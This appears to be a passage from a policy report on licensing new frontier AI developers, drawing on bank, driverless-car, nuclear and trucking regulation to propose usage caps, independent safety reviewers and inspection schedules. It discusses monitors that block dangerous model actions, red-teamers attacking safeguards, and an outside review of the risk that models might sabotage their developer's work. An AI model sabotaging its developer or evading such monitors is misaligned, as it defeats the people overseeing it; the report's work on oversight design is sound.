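APRA (2021) told a parliamentary committee that it had taken Xinja's closure into account when it reviewed the scheme. From August 2021 a restricted bank had to launch both a deposit product and an income-earning product, such as a loan, before it could get a full licence, which Xinja could not have done with deposits alone. New banks also needed better plans for closing down, including a way to return deposits. APRA could keep a deposit limit after granting a full licence and lift it once the bank showed that its growth was under control and it could still close in an orderly way.

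The restricted licence attracted few companies. By July 2025, APRA had granted seven; five holders had gone on to full licences, but two of those had since left banking (APRA's *Improving the licensing framework for authorised deposit-taking institutions*). Nobody had applied in more than four years. Holders had struggled to raise capital even after passing milestones that APRA had expected to reassure investors. The industry body AFIA (2025) argued that scrapping the scheme would stifle new entrants. It wanted a longer restricted period, with products and capital requirements expanding in stages. But former holders told APRA that two years was already a long time to maintain their capital, and that they would prefer a shorter process.

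APRA decided in May 2026 to end the scheme (APRA, *A more efficient and transparent bank licensing framework*, 2026). It released the replacement on 10 November (APRA, *Licensing for authorised deposit-taking institutions*, 2026). Every applicant now has 12 months to meet a single published set of criteria.

Seven companies are too few to show how much of this the cap caused, and several were trying to raise money during a pandemic. But the terms were discouraging, because a company needed A$4 million in capital to take at most A$2 million in deposits, and had to hold matching liquid assets. The cap ensured that a bank could do almost no harm, but it also left the bank with very little to show investors.

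An AI regulator would also have to change which applicants can go straight to a full licence. APRA expected subsidiaries of existing banks and large corporations to do so because they had the money and staff. A technology conglomerate that starts building frontier models also has money and staff, but it may have no record of handling the risks, so it should face the same limits as a start-up.

### Driverless cars in California

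California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) widens permits for driverless vehicles in steps. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for a light vehicle, or 500,000 for a heavy one. It must also submit a safety case covering the hardware, the software and how the company runs its fleet. The rules opened the state to heavy driverless trucks for the first time, and the Teamsters union sued over that part in August, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

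Regulators can also narrow the permits. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. After a series of incidents that month, Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request. In October another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so it had formally returned to the first step. It never resumed commercial driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

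In 2023 the California DMV had to ask Cruise to shrink its fleet, but the 2026 rules let it restrict a company's fleet size and the locations, speeds and weather in which its vehicles may drive. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported in November that the DMV had barred Waymo, the largest American operator, from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, so experience had not exempted it from limits. A regulator that can bar a company from one type of road may act sooner than one that can only shut the company down.

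American drone rules may use fleet size in a similar way. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed letting a delivery company with a simple permit fly up to 100 active drones beyond the operator's sight. A company with a larger fleet would need a certificate, which involves closer oversight.

California's mileage requirement is too small to show that a vehicle rarely kills anyone. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its vehicles do better, a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death, which is 5,000 times the requirement for a light vehicle. The DMV therefore relies on the safety case and on company reports of more frequent events, including collisions, hard braking, system failures and stranded vehicles. Since July, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see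 a driverless car break a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours.

### What an AI licence could cap

No regulator licenses AI developers in this way, so the caps below are extrapolation, and the figures are only examples.

| What the licence caps | Example for a new developer | Main difficulty |
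|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 people or organisations with checked identities | One business customer may serve millions of people through its own app |
| Volume | 200,000 uses a week | A use may be one short answer or a task lasting several days |
| Customer type | Organisations with their own security staff | Whoever approves customers can favour friends |
| Sensitive uses | No medical decisions, and no control of power or water systems | Customers may hide what they are doing |
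| Autonomy | One hour of unattended work; human approval for payments and changes to live systems | People may approve actions without reading them |
| Access to weights | No publication or transfer to customers | A thief would ignore the rule |

The autonomy cap most resembles California's first step. A person checks each important action, as a safety driver does, and the licence removes this requirement for one type of task at a time. The regulator could start with tasks that are easy to reverse, such as editing a draft, and leave bank transfers until much later. Customers who approved 500 harmless requests in a row would probably stop reading them, so inspectors should occasionally insert a harmful one to test whether customers are still checking.

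Caps on users and volume need careful definitions. If a licence counted only the developer's direct customers, a newcomer could sell access to one popular messaging app and reach much of a country's population. The licence should count end users and require resellers to report them. For volume, it could count tasks and hours of unattended work separately, so that a company could not stay within the cap by replacing a thousand short answers with a thousand week-long projects.

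The regulator would also find it hard to check volume from the outside. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters serves 200,000 uses a week, at 5,000 tokens each. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP. About three of the chips described earlier could do that in a week, even at a tenth of their theoretical speed. A developer with 10,000 chips could serve ten times its allowance with no visible effect on its cloud bills. Inspectors would have to rely on the developer's logs and compare them with payment records and what customers say they received.

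These caps need to apply only to models near a danger threshold. APRA let a restricted bank keep selling its existing products, such as prepaid cards and personal loans, to the general public. A new AI developer could similarly keep selling its older and weaker models to earn some income while its new model is restricted.

### Limited releases in 2026

Two established developers restricted access to new models in 2026. One was Anthropic, which in April gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In June it released Fable, a model of the same class, to the general public, but limited its uses with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

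OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and told officials which partners had access. The preview began on 26 June. News that the administration had cleared a broad launch came 12 days later, on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress.

Both companies could find suitable partners quickly because large organisations already used their products. A newcomer may not know any banks or power companies willing to try an unfamiliar model. Both companies restricted access because of what their models could do, and neither was on probation. These releases show that developers can restrict access to a powerful model, but they provide little evidence about whether a regulator can judge an inexperienced company from a restricted release.

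Customer lists are politically sensitive. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that accepts one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuses the other's. A licence could reduce this risk by setting public conditions for customers and letting the developer choose among those who qualify. Officials would audit the developer's choices afterwards but have no say over individual customers.

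### How many clean uses are enough

A cap on use slows the collection of the evidence the regulator needs to lift the cap. By the calculation used earlier for test trials, a developer needs about three million uses without a serious failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that such failures happen less than once in a million uses. At 200,000 uses a week, that takes 15 weeks.

A single failure does not prove that the model misses the standard, but it raises the number of uses needed to about 4.7 million.

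| Weekly cap | Time needed with no failures | Time needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 uses | 150 weeks | 237 weeks |
| 200,000 uses | 15 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 2 million uses | 1.5 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

Even if nothing went wrong, a developer would still be under the lowest cap when an 18-month provisional licence ended. A preview as short as GPT-5.6's, at 200,000 uses a week, would produce about 340,000 uses. If there were no failures, that would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 110,000.

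Under a tight cap, this test is much better at exposing dangerous models than at clearing safe ones. A model that fails on average once in three million uses is three times as safe as the standard requires, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of passing the test by completing three million uses without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need to be about 28 times as safe as the standard. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 98 per cent chance of failing at least once in the first two weeks.

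Gathering this evidence is harder in real use. If the developer notices only half of its model's serious failures, it needs six million uses with no detected serious failure instead of three million. If it replaces the model every six weeks, each version gets 1.2 million uses before the count restarts. The regulator could carry over evidence from one version to the next when the change is small, but a small change in training sometimes has a large effect on behaviour.

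The early customers may also be too well behaved to test the model's safeguards. Staff and friends of an Australian bank were unlikely to defraud it, and trusted partners are unlikely to ask an AI model for help with a crime. Three million uses by such customers could show that the model rarely makes a damaging mistake in ordinary work, but would provide very little evidence of how well its safeguards resist criminals. The regulator should add people paid to attack the safeguards to the limited release and count their results separately.

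The regulator could also raise the cap before the full three million uses are complete. If the earlier stages produced no failures and the next stage allows as many uses as all of them combined, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the expected number of failures in the next stage is below about three. If the next stage allows 100 times as many uses, that bound rises to about 300. A newcomer that starts at 200,000 uses a week for four weeks, then moves to 400,000 for two weeks and 800,000 for another two, would reach three million in the eighth week instead of the fifteenth. Xinja's deposits, by contrast, grew to 126 times its old limit after a single decision.

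The regulator can learn faster still from events that are more frequent than serious failures, as California does from hard braking. Suppose established developers' records show one serious failure for every 1,000 dangerous actions that a monitor blocks. A failure rate of one in a million uses would then correspond to one blocked action in 1,000 uses, or about 200 a week under the original cap. A few days of records would be enough for a rough estimate. But a newcomer's monitor may be worse than its rivals' and block fewer actions because it misses more of them. To interpret its figures, inspectors would first need to plant dangerous requests and measure what share the monitor catches.

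### Harms that depend on the number of users, and harms that don't

A cap on use works best against harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or a fault that affects many businesses at once. Suppose a model damages a customer's data once in 100,000 uses, and the developer takes two weeks to find and fix the fault. About four customers would lose data if the model were used 200,000 times a week, and about 4,000 if it were used 200 million times.

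A cap on the number of customers does not prevent theft of the weights or limit internal deployment, where a company's own staff may give a model more freedom and better access to company systems than any customer would. The licence would need other conditions to address both.

A cap on user numbers also does little to stop a single user who could cause a catastrophe, because somebody planning to make a weapon will look for a service that accepts them, and may prefer a new company with untested safeguards. A cap would help much more if a newcomer's users were a random sample. If one person in ten million would use a model to make a weapon, cutting the number of users from ten million to 10,000 would then cut the chance of including such a person from about 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Checking identities would help more than limiting numbers, though a determined person could still use a stolen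 account or work for an approved customer.

The comparison with Australian banks is weakest here. If a restricted bank failed, its depositors could lose at most A$2 million between them, and APRA made sure that the bank could repay that amount. With an AI model, one conversation could do more harm than all the others put together. A developer can shut down a hosted model quickly, but it can't take back instructions that a user has already copied.

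Under the first section's rule, a restriction is worthwhile only if it reduces the possible harm by a larger factor than the benefit. A simple cap on volume usually fails this test. Suppose that half the expected harm from an unfit developer is proportional to use, the other half does not depend on use, and the benefits are all proportional to use. A cap at a twentieth of normal use would then leave 52.5 per cent of the harm but only 5 per cent of the benefits. The ratio of harm to benefit, which was 50 in the earlier example, would rise to 525. Even if all the harm were proportional to use, the ratio would stay the same.

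The regulator can improve this result by choosing which uses to allow first. Organisations that repair widely used software may benefit far more from a model than the average customer and be much less likely to misuse it. If they made up a twentieth of normal use but accounted for half of its benefit, the ratio would fall back to about 52. The rest of the case for a cap depends on what people learn while it is in force. Finding the data fault at 200,000 uses a week protects every later customer, but if the cap remains after the developer has fixed the fault, it excludes useful customers while people learn little more.

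### The cost to the newcomer

If customers paid 50 cents for each use, 200,000 uses a week would bring in $100,000. The start-up from the earlier examples spends about $13.5 million a week, so sales would cover less than 1 per cent of its costs. Fifteen weeks under the cap would cost it about $200 million, or $108 million if the cap rose in stages over eight weeks. Australian start-ups had the same problem on a smaller scale. If investors expected the cap to last for a full 18-month licence, many would not fund the company.

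APRA let restricted banks advertise and build a waiting list. A new AI developer could do the same, and signed orders from waiting customers would give investors some evidence of demand. Those orders would be more useful to investors if the licence specified in advance how much the cap would rise at each stage and what the developer had to show first.

Customers would lose less than the company, because most of them could use a rival's model in the meantime. Many criminals could also switch. Where an established developer or an open-weight model already offers the same abilities, a cap on the newcomer mainly moves use to other models. It prevents harm only to the extent that the newcomer's safeguards are worse than those of the alternatives. Long caps are therefore harder to justify for a developer that is catching up than for one whose model can do something dangerous that no other available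 model can.

Lax approval is most likely when the limited release leaves out the hard part of the business. Before its cap comes off, a developer should have dealt with the kinds of customers and tasks it will have afterwards, including people who try to break its safeguards. It should also practise withdrawing the model. It could switch the service off for an afternoon for customers who consent, check that every copy had stopped and measure how long this took. APRA asked new banks for a credible plan to return deposits before they took any. An AI developer could rehearse its withdrawal plan while it has 10,000 users, which would be much less disruptive than first trying it with 100 million.

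## What would a requirement for independent safety staff add?

Hold points, provisional licences and caps all depend on information that the developer produces, such as test results, logs and forecasts. An inspector who visits for a week may never learn that an engineer doubted a result or that a manager softened the summary. A licence could require a new developer to employ people who look for such problems every day and are free to report them. British nuclear licences contain similar requirements.

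### How to test independence

ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) treats people as independent if they don't manage the activity they are reviewing, have no vested interest in it and did not help develop the decision. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025), a guide by and for the nuclear industry, adds that reviewers should choose their own topics and be able to go anywhere and speak to anyone. Senior leaders must formally approve putting any area off limits.

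An inspector could check an AI developer's arrangements with five questions. The answers on pay and dismissal go further than the nuclear guidance.

| Question | Real independence | Independence in name only | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires and dismisses them? | Directors who do not run the company | The executive whose work they review | Contracts and records of departures |
| Who sets their pay? | The same directors, with no reward for launches | A product manager | Pay and share records |
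| To whom do they report? | A safety director, with direct access to the board | The head of research | Minutes of private meetings with the board |
| What may they see? | Everything, apart from written exclusions | Whatever the project team sends them | System permissions and the time taken to answer requests |
| Can they stop work? | Yes, until the board decides | They can only send a warning | Drills and past stops |

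Pay is a particular problem at AI companies because so much of it comes in shares. If a launch raises a company's value by a fifth, a reviewer with $2 million in shares gains $400,000. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, a test that any employee with shares would fail. A start-up could pay its reviewers in cash instead, but it would then have less money to spend on chips.

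The nuclear guidance is less clear about stopping work. ONR expects reviewers to be able to advise managers to halt an activity, and expects a plant to return to service only if the reviewers agree. Under the industry guide, the responsible manager must consider the reviewers' view but still makes the decision. In practice, a manager can probably overrule the reviewers but has to record doing so.

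### Researchers, reviewers and auditors

Suppose a company is about to release a model that could help hackers. A *safety researcher* has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. An *internal reviewer* judges whether the test results justify the release. An *internal auditor* checks whether such reviews happen as promised and whether managers act on them. An outside expert placed in the company could do any of these jobs while employed by another organisation.

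A company can employ many safety researchers and still have no one independent to judge their work. The researcher who designed a safeguard is the best person to explain it but should not decide whether it is good enough. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) therefore recommends separate management for the people who develop a system and the people who test it.

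Outside directors work part-time and rely on executives for information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that an internal auditor who reports to the board can tell directors how far to trust that information and give whistleblowers somewhere to raise concerns. He concedes that auditors slow a company down and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them.

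Schuett's earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), fits the auditor into a scheme that many banks use. The managers who build and sell a product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk and law support and challenge those managers. Auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board. A medium-sized AI laboratory, which usually has no audit team, could start by giving the audit role to one person.

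Schuett found no good studies of whether this scheme reduces risk, even though it is popular. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. In that survey, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But passing an audit may make managers feel safer even if the actual risk has not fallen.

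Audits may also come too late. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models have come out about every 110 days. At that rate, about three models would come out between audits. Shorter reviews of six to eight weeks could cover urgent problems but provide less assurance. A newcomer would need a reviewer to examine each important decision, and an auditor to check periodically that the reviewer was doing the job.

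### What British nuclear licences require

Three of the 36 standard conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) deal most directly with people and organisation.

Condition 12 allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to do work that may affect safety. Where appropriate, the company must also appoint authorised people to supervise operations, and ONR can remove any it considers unfit. The condition sets no minimum years of experience, so the company can make a case for someone with an unusual background.

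Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the company's operations. The committee can meet only if five members are present, one of them independent. ONR approves its terms of reference, can object to any member, and must receive a full record within 14 days of each meeting. The committee only gives advice, but if the company intends to reject any of that advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why.

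Condition 36 requires the company to have enough money and staff to operate safely. It must classify changes to its structure or resources by their importance for safety, and justify them in writing. ONR can order the company to halt a change, and the company cannot then resume it without ONR's consent.

The case of British Energy, which ran nuclear power stations, shows why a regulator might want that power. In 1996 the company planned to cut jobs over three years. A minister told Parliament that the company had made clear that the cuts would not compromise its commitment to safety (Hansard, 1996). In 1999 eleven nuclear inspectors led an audit of whether its two licensed subsidiaries could still meet their duties with fewer staff, according to HSE, the safety regulator at the time. The audit led to 103 recommendations, and the chief inspector, Laurence Williams, refused to allow further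 cuts to safety-related staff until the company had dealt with them. *The strategy of closure*, in Nuclear Engineering International, predicted that this would take until well into 2002. Nuclear Engineering International also reported that regulators added Condition 36 to every site licence in August 1999.

Before it gets a licence, a new nuclear company has to show that it will have the right people. It does so partly through a *nuclear baseline*, which sets out the structure, staff and skills it needs to manage safety (ONR, *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline*). ONR approves the safety committee's terms of reference after granting the licence, in the seven days before it comes into force (ONR, *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites*, 2022). ONR can also use later hold points to make sure the organisation develops as construction proceeds.

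Even so, preparation can be slow. ONR met staff of NNB GenCo, the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station, over about three years before its final check of the company's Condition 36 arrangements in June 2012. An AI start-up could not wait that long, so its regulator would have to accept fewer posts and simpler paperwork at the start.

### Safety staff at AI companies

Existing AI rules deal more with reporting than with authority. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many developers have signed, requires a company to decide who will check its management of systemic risks and to report the results to its board. Gomez and colleagues note that the code doesn't specify whether those people should be employees or outsiders.

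California's SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger. Only large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which again leaves out newcomers without revenue. Anthropic's proposed framework would require such a channel for contractors as well as employees, and would ban contracts that restrict them from reporting to the authorities. Each company would also have to name the officer primarily accountable for its safety framework. That officer could be the executive who decides when to release a model, because the proposal relies on outside evaluators for independence.

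OpenAI's history offers evidence both for and against the idea that safety staff have real authority. Its safety committee's two requests for delays, mentioned earlier, support the idea. But in May 2024 the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Less than a year earlier, it had promised the team's work a fifth of the computing power it had secured at that point. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The team's members were researchers, not reviewers, but reviewers also need computing power to run their own tests, so a company could weaken them by withholding it, without dismissing anyone.

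Even a board with full legal powers may not prevail. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. After protests from staff and the public, he returned within days and several directors left. Schuett thinks it is hard to tell whether an internal auditor would have changed anything. An auditor could have given the directors better evidence but could not have won them the staff's support.

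Outside reviewers have a different weakness, which is that they may not see the evidence themselves. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not itself inspect most of the sensitive evidence. An employee with full access could have checked those answers against the records.

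### A draft licence condition

No AI regulator has issued a condition like the one below, which adapts the British nuclear conditions to a new developer. The numbers are only suggestions.

1. **Posts.** Before its first training run that may produce a model near a danger threshold, the company fills four posts: an accountable executive, a head of security, a head of safety review and an internal auditor. The reviewer and the auditor have no role in developing models.
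2. **Numbers.** The company gives the regulator a staffing plan based on the largest training run and widest release it expects in the next 12 months. It does not begin either until the staff are in place.
3. **Appointment and pay.** Directors who do not run the company appoint the reviewer and the auditor and set their pay, which does not depend on launches, revenue or the share price.
4. **Changes.** The company gives the regulator 30 days' notice before it dismisses, demotes or reassigns either person, or cuts their staff, budget or computing power by more than a tenth. The regulator may halt a cut, and may keep the next hold point closed until the company has replaced anyone it dismisses.
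5. **Access.** Both may see any record, attend any meeting and test any model. The board approves exceptions in writing and sends them to the regulator.
6. **Stopping work.** The reviewer may stop a training run or a release for up to 72 hours. Only the board may lift the stop early, and it sends its reasons to the regulator within a day.
7. **Reporting.** Both meet the board every quarter without executives present, and may contact the regulator at any time without permission.

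The second clause is based on planned size because a company that hires reviewers only after it has grown will go through its riskiest period without them. Bank regulators similarly expect a new bank's capital to match its planned growth.

The 30-day notice period would delay only a reviewer's dismissal. If the company suspects that a reviewer is copying model weights, it should still cut off that person's access within minutes and tell the regulator the same day. A reviewer who resigns could leave freely, but the regulator should ask for a private interview, since people sometimes resign because managers ignored them.

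A temporary stop is fairly cheap. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, leaving 10,000 chips idle for 72 hours costs $1.44 million, or 0.2 per cent of the example start-up's $700 million annual budget. An over-cautious reviewer could still do serious damage by stopping work every week, so a second stop over the same concern should require new evidence or the board's agreement.

### A 40-person company and a 2,000-person company

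The number of reviewers should depend on their workload. Suppose each model goes through the six hold points described earlier, and each review takes ten person-weeks. Reviewers also check access logs, run drills and follow up on staff concerns. Assume this takes one full-time person for every 100 employees, with a minimum of one.

| | 40-person company | 2,000-person company |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models a year | 1 | 5 |
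| Hold-point reviews, in person-weeks | 60 | 300 |
| Routine checks, in person-weeks | 44 | 880 |
| Reviewers needed, at 44 weeks each a year | 3 | 27 |
| Share of staff | 7.5% | 1.4% |

No single percentage would suit both companies. A 2 per cent rule would give the small company less than one reviewer and the large one 40, while a 7.5 per cent rule would require 150 at the large one. If each reviewer cost $1 million a year, three would cost the small company $3 million, a trivial part of a $700 million budget.

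Keeping the posts filled would be harder. If each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in a year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the small company's three reviewers will leave during an 18-month licence. A rule that stopped all work whenever a post was vacant would probably stop the small company at least once. One departure would have little effect on the large company's team of 27. The licence should allow a qualified deputy to cover a vacant post for 60 days, but bar new large training runs during that time.

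In a company of 40, everyone who understands a model well enough to review it may have helped build it. The founders may also control the board, so a reviewer who reports to the board would still be reporting to the people under review. The draft condition would work in such a company only if at least one director had no management role and no close ties to the founders. The seven-member nuclear committee would be too large, since seven employees would be 17.5 per cent of the staff. A committee of three, two of them from outside the company, might be enough.

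In a company of 2,000, reviewers may hear about a decision only after it has been made. Schuett's paper on the three lines warns that people in oversight roles may not realise that they see only what project teams choose to show them. Reviewers would therefore need automatic access to plans and test results. A large company can also disperse a troublesome team through a reorganisation without dismissing anyone, so the draft requires notice of reassignments and of cuts to computing power.

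### Scarce experts and powerless ones

A staffing rule could keep new developers out even though they can afford the salaries. Schuett found few candidates with experience of both AI and auditing, and most people who have managed the risks of frontier models work for established developers. If a licence required five years' experience of managing those risks, established developers could keep out a rival by paying their own staff enough to stay.

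If safety staff have no authority, a regulator may approve a developer too easily because its organisation chart looks impressive. Before hackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017, it had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but Gomez and colleagues point out that it had still failed to fix known security holes.

Giving safety reviewers more authority can make up for less expertise, which helps new developers. Suppose an experienced reviewer notices 90 per cent of a company's unsafe decisions, but managers act on only 20 per cent of the warnings. The company then corrects 18 per cent of its unsafe decisions. If a less experienced reviewer notices only 40 per cent but managers act on 90 per cent of the warnings, the company corrects 36 per cent. A regulator could therefore insist that safety staff have strong powers but accept people from other fields,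 such as nuclear inspectors or bank auditors who had trained in AI, provided that somebody on the team understood the models in depth.

Inspectors would have to judge the reviewer's authority from what happens in practice. They could compare the reviewer's warnings with later decisions and check how long managers took to reply. A year without objections could mean the company is careful, or that the reviewer is timid or never saw the important decisions. In the rehearsal with a small model, described earlier, the reviewer could also order a stop without warning, to see how the board responds.

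### Sharing or borrowing staff

Small companies could share reviewers. In the example above, the 40-person company needs 2.4 full-time reviewers, so it has to hire three. Five such companies would hire 15 on their own, but could share 12, who would also cover for one another's absences. But each reviewer would learn the secrets of several competitors, and a mistake in the group's methods could affect all five companies. A separate organisation would have to employ the reviewers and control what information they could take from one company to another.

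An established developer could also lend staff to a newcomer. They would have the right experience, but they would probably return to a rival that benefits from the newcomer's delays and would like to know its methods. Staff seconded from a government laboratory would not have this commercial conflict. They should not take part in the regulator's later assessment of their work, and the regulator would still need its own inspectors on site.

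British nuclear practice limits how far a licensed company can rely on outside staff for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the company to keep its core safety capability in-house, and distinguishes contractors from staff seconded by a parent company. The industry guide is slightly more flexible and lets embedded contractors count towards the permanent review team. But the company must keep enough expertise to understand and question the work it buys.

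Of the four posts in the draft, the auditor's is the easiest to fill from outside. The British app-based bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later combined its own staff with outside specialists, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues favour a mix of staff and outside specialists for AI developers, with an employee in charge who can limit outsiders' access to the most sensitive material. A new developer could start with outside auditors and bring the work in-house gradually, as Monzo did, and it could share some reviewers with other companies. But its accountable executive and its heads of security and safety review should be full-time employees from the start, because a shared reviewer may be busy at another company when somebody has to stop a training run.

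## How should inspection be stepped up in a developer's first years?

A company's safety staff see more of it than any outside inspector can, but the company pays them, so a regulator needs its own inspectors to check their work. American bank regulators inspect banks most heavily in their first years. The United States takes a similar approach to new trucking companies, and officials have published crash figures that show how little an inspection programme may achieve.

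### The first three years of an American bank

A new bank has no track record, so its success depends largely on its managers, capital and business plan, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) *Deposit Insurance Applications Procedures Manual* (2017). The FDIC therefore attaches conditions to its approval.

The main requirement concerns capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. Under FDIC's *Applying for Deposit Insurance* (2025), a handbook for founders, a new bank should keep capital of at least 8 per cent of its assets for its first three years, and its business plan may not assume that it will raise more money in that time. A bank that projects $250 million in assets in year three therefore needs $20 million on opening day. If it has only $50 million in assets after a year, that $20 million is 40 per cent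 of its assets, five times the minimum. If the founders expect to lose $3 million before the bank makes a profit, they need to start with $23 million.

So the founders pay in advance for their planned growth. They also can't grow much faster than planned, because at $300 million in assets the same $20 million would be only 6.7 per cent.

The bank must also keep to its business plan and notify its regulator before any material change. The FDIC's examples include new products, extra branches, a new outside partner, and growth well above or below the projections. In complex or risky cases, it can require approval instead of notice. Slow growth presumably counts because a bank without enough customers may seek riskier ones.

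Examiners visit a new bank every 6 to 12 months, while an established bank may go up to 18 months between visits, according to *Phoenix Rising*, a newsletter from the law firm Vedder Price. The FDIC official who handles a new bank's application also supervises the bank after it opens, so the agency keeps what it learned about the founders.

### From three years to seven and back

In August 2009, during the financial crisis, the FDIC extended the de novo period for the banks it supervises directly from three years to seven. Mondaq's *FDIC Expands De Novo Period* (2009) gives the agency's reasons. New banks posed an elevated risk to the insurance fund, and those that got into trouble in their first seven years shared traits including rapid growth, weak risk management and large departures from their approved plans. New banks' loans were also too recent to judge, since a three-year-old bank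 can look healthy because its borrowers have not yet had time to default.

Under the longer timetable, examiners made a limited visit within six months and a full examination within a year, then returned every year until the end of year seven. Before the end of year three, the bank had to submit a plan for years four to seven. Any material change in those years needed approval, and a bank that went ahead without it risked a fine.

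The FDIC returned to three years in April 2016. Vedder Price describes the change as a show of support for new banks, after very few had applied since the crisis. The FDIC was reacting to lax approval in 2009 and to blocked entry in 2016. Neither length seems to be based on measuring when new banks become as safe as old ones.

The October 2025 edition of the FDIC's handbook kept both the three years and the 8 per cent. Congress's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, which became law on 11 July 2026 without the president's signature (Miller, 2026), lets regulators write rules that phase in a new bank's capital requirements over two years. A bank qualifies only if it has less than $10 billion in assets and gains deposit insurance between 2026 and 2028. Under such rules, the bank in the example might open with less than $20 million and raise the rest as it grew. That would help founders, but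 if investors then refused to provide the rest, the bank would already hold customers' deposits.

The Act also lets these banks ask to change their business plans during their first two years. The regulator has 180 days to decide, and if it misses the deadline the request counts as approved. (The clause on missed deadlines refers to 90 days, probably a drafting error.) Start-ups still have to ask, and can go ahead without a decision only if the regulator misses the deadline, although an analyst quoted by Seay (2026) said they could now change their business models without pre-approval.

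A second bill would set the deadline at 90 days and make the scheme permanent unless regulators find in the first half of 2031 that it has significantly harmed banks' safety, according to the House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 6955, the Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026). The House passed the bill by 270 votes to 155 on 21 July and sent it to the Senate, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House passes Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026).

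### New trucking companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) monitors each new interstate trucking or bus company for 18 months. Officials track its crashes and roadside inspections and audit it once, normally within a year. According to the FMCSA, a company fails if it breaks any one of 16 basic rules, for example by having no drug-testing programme. The Oklahoma Department of Public Safety says the audit is pass or fail and carries no fines.

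Congress asked whether the programme reduced crashes. FMCSA's *The New Entrant Safety Review Report to Congress* (2017) acknowledged a "lack of improvement in crash performance" among new companies as a whole, though they did break fewer rules over time. Among those in the 2014 figures, the share of roadside inspections that led to a driver or vehicle being ordered off the road fell from 29.6 per cent in the first month to 22.6 per cent in the eighteenth, compared with about 15 per cent for older companies. Some of the fall among new companies may have come from the worst ones closing.

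Later figures are worse. In *New Entrant Training and Testing*, Stowe (2024) found that companies that had completed the programme had about twice as many crashes over the next two years as established companies of similar size.

| Comparison | Crashes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All new companies and all others, 2015 | 3.31 and 2.10 per 100 vehicles | Every new company was in the programme |
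| 174,247 graduates and 696,988 established companies of similar size, 2015–20 | 8.64 and 4.26 per 100 vehicles | Every new company was in the programme |
| 221 companies given a half-day of training and 6,434 untrained new ones, 2005–06 | 0.060 to 0.065 and 0.112 per driver | Careful companies may have been likelier to take part |
| 170 companies trained in groups and 11,561 untrained new ones, 2010–12 | 0.067 and 0.085 per driver | The same, and the analysis left out trainees who skipped a practice audit |

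The first two comparisons show that passing the audit and surviving 18 months is poor evidence that a company is as safe as an established one. They can't show whether the programme prevented crashes, because every new company was in it. The programme might have prevented many crashes and still left the companies that completed it twice as dangerous as established ones.

The Montana results are more encouraging, though the slides overstate the difference in the second project. They put it at nearly 30 per cent, but 0.067 is only 21 per cent below 0.085. Even so, it's plausible that spending half a day teaching a newcomer what the rules are for does more good than auditing its files.

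The FMCSA blamed its poor results partly on having to audit every new company. Those whose drivers or vehicles had failed at least half of their recent roadside inspections had 7.12 crashes per 100 vehicles, more than twice the average for new companies. The agency asked Congress to drop the universal audit so it could concentrate on companies like these.

### An inspection schedule for AI developers

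The arrangements below are extrapolation from banks and trucks, and the numbers are starting points.

| Element | For a new AI developer |
|---|---|
| Scheduled examinations | A first visit before the first large training run, then a full examination every six months |
| Examinations after growth | Another visit when computing power triples, staff double or users increase fivefold |
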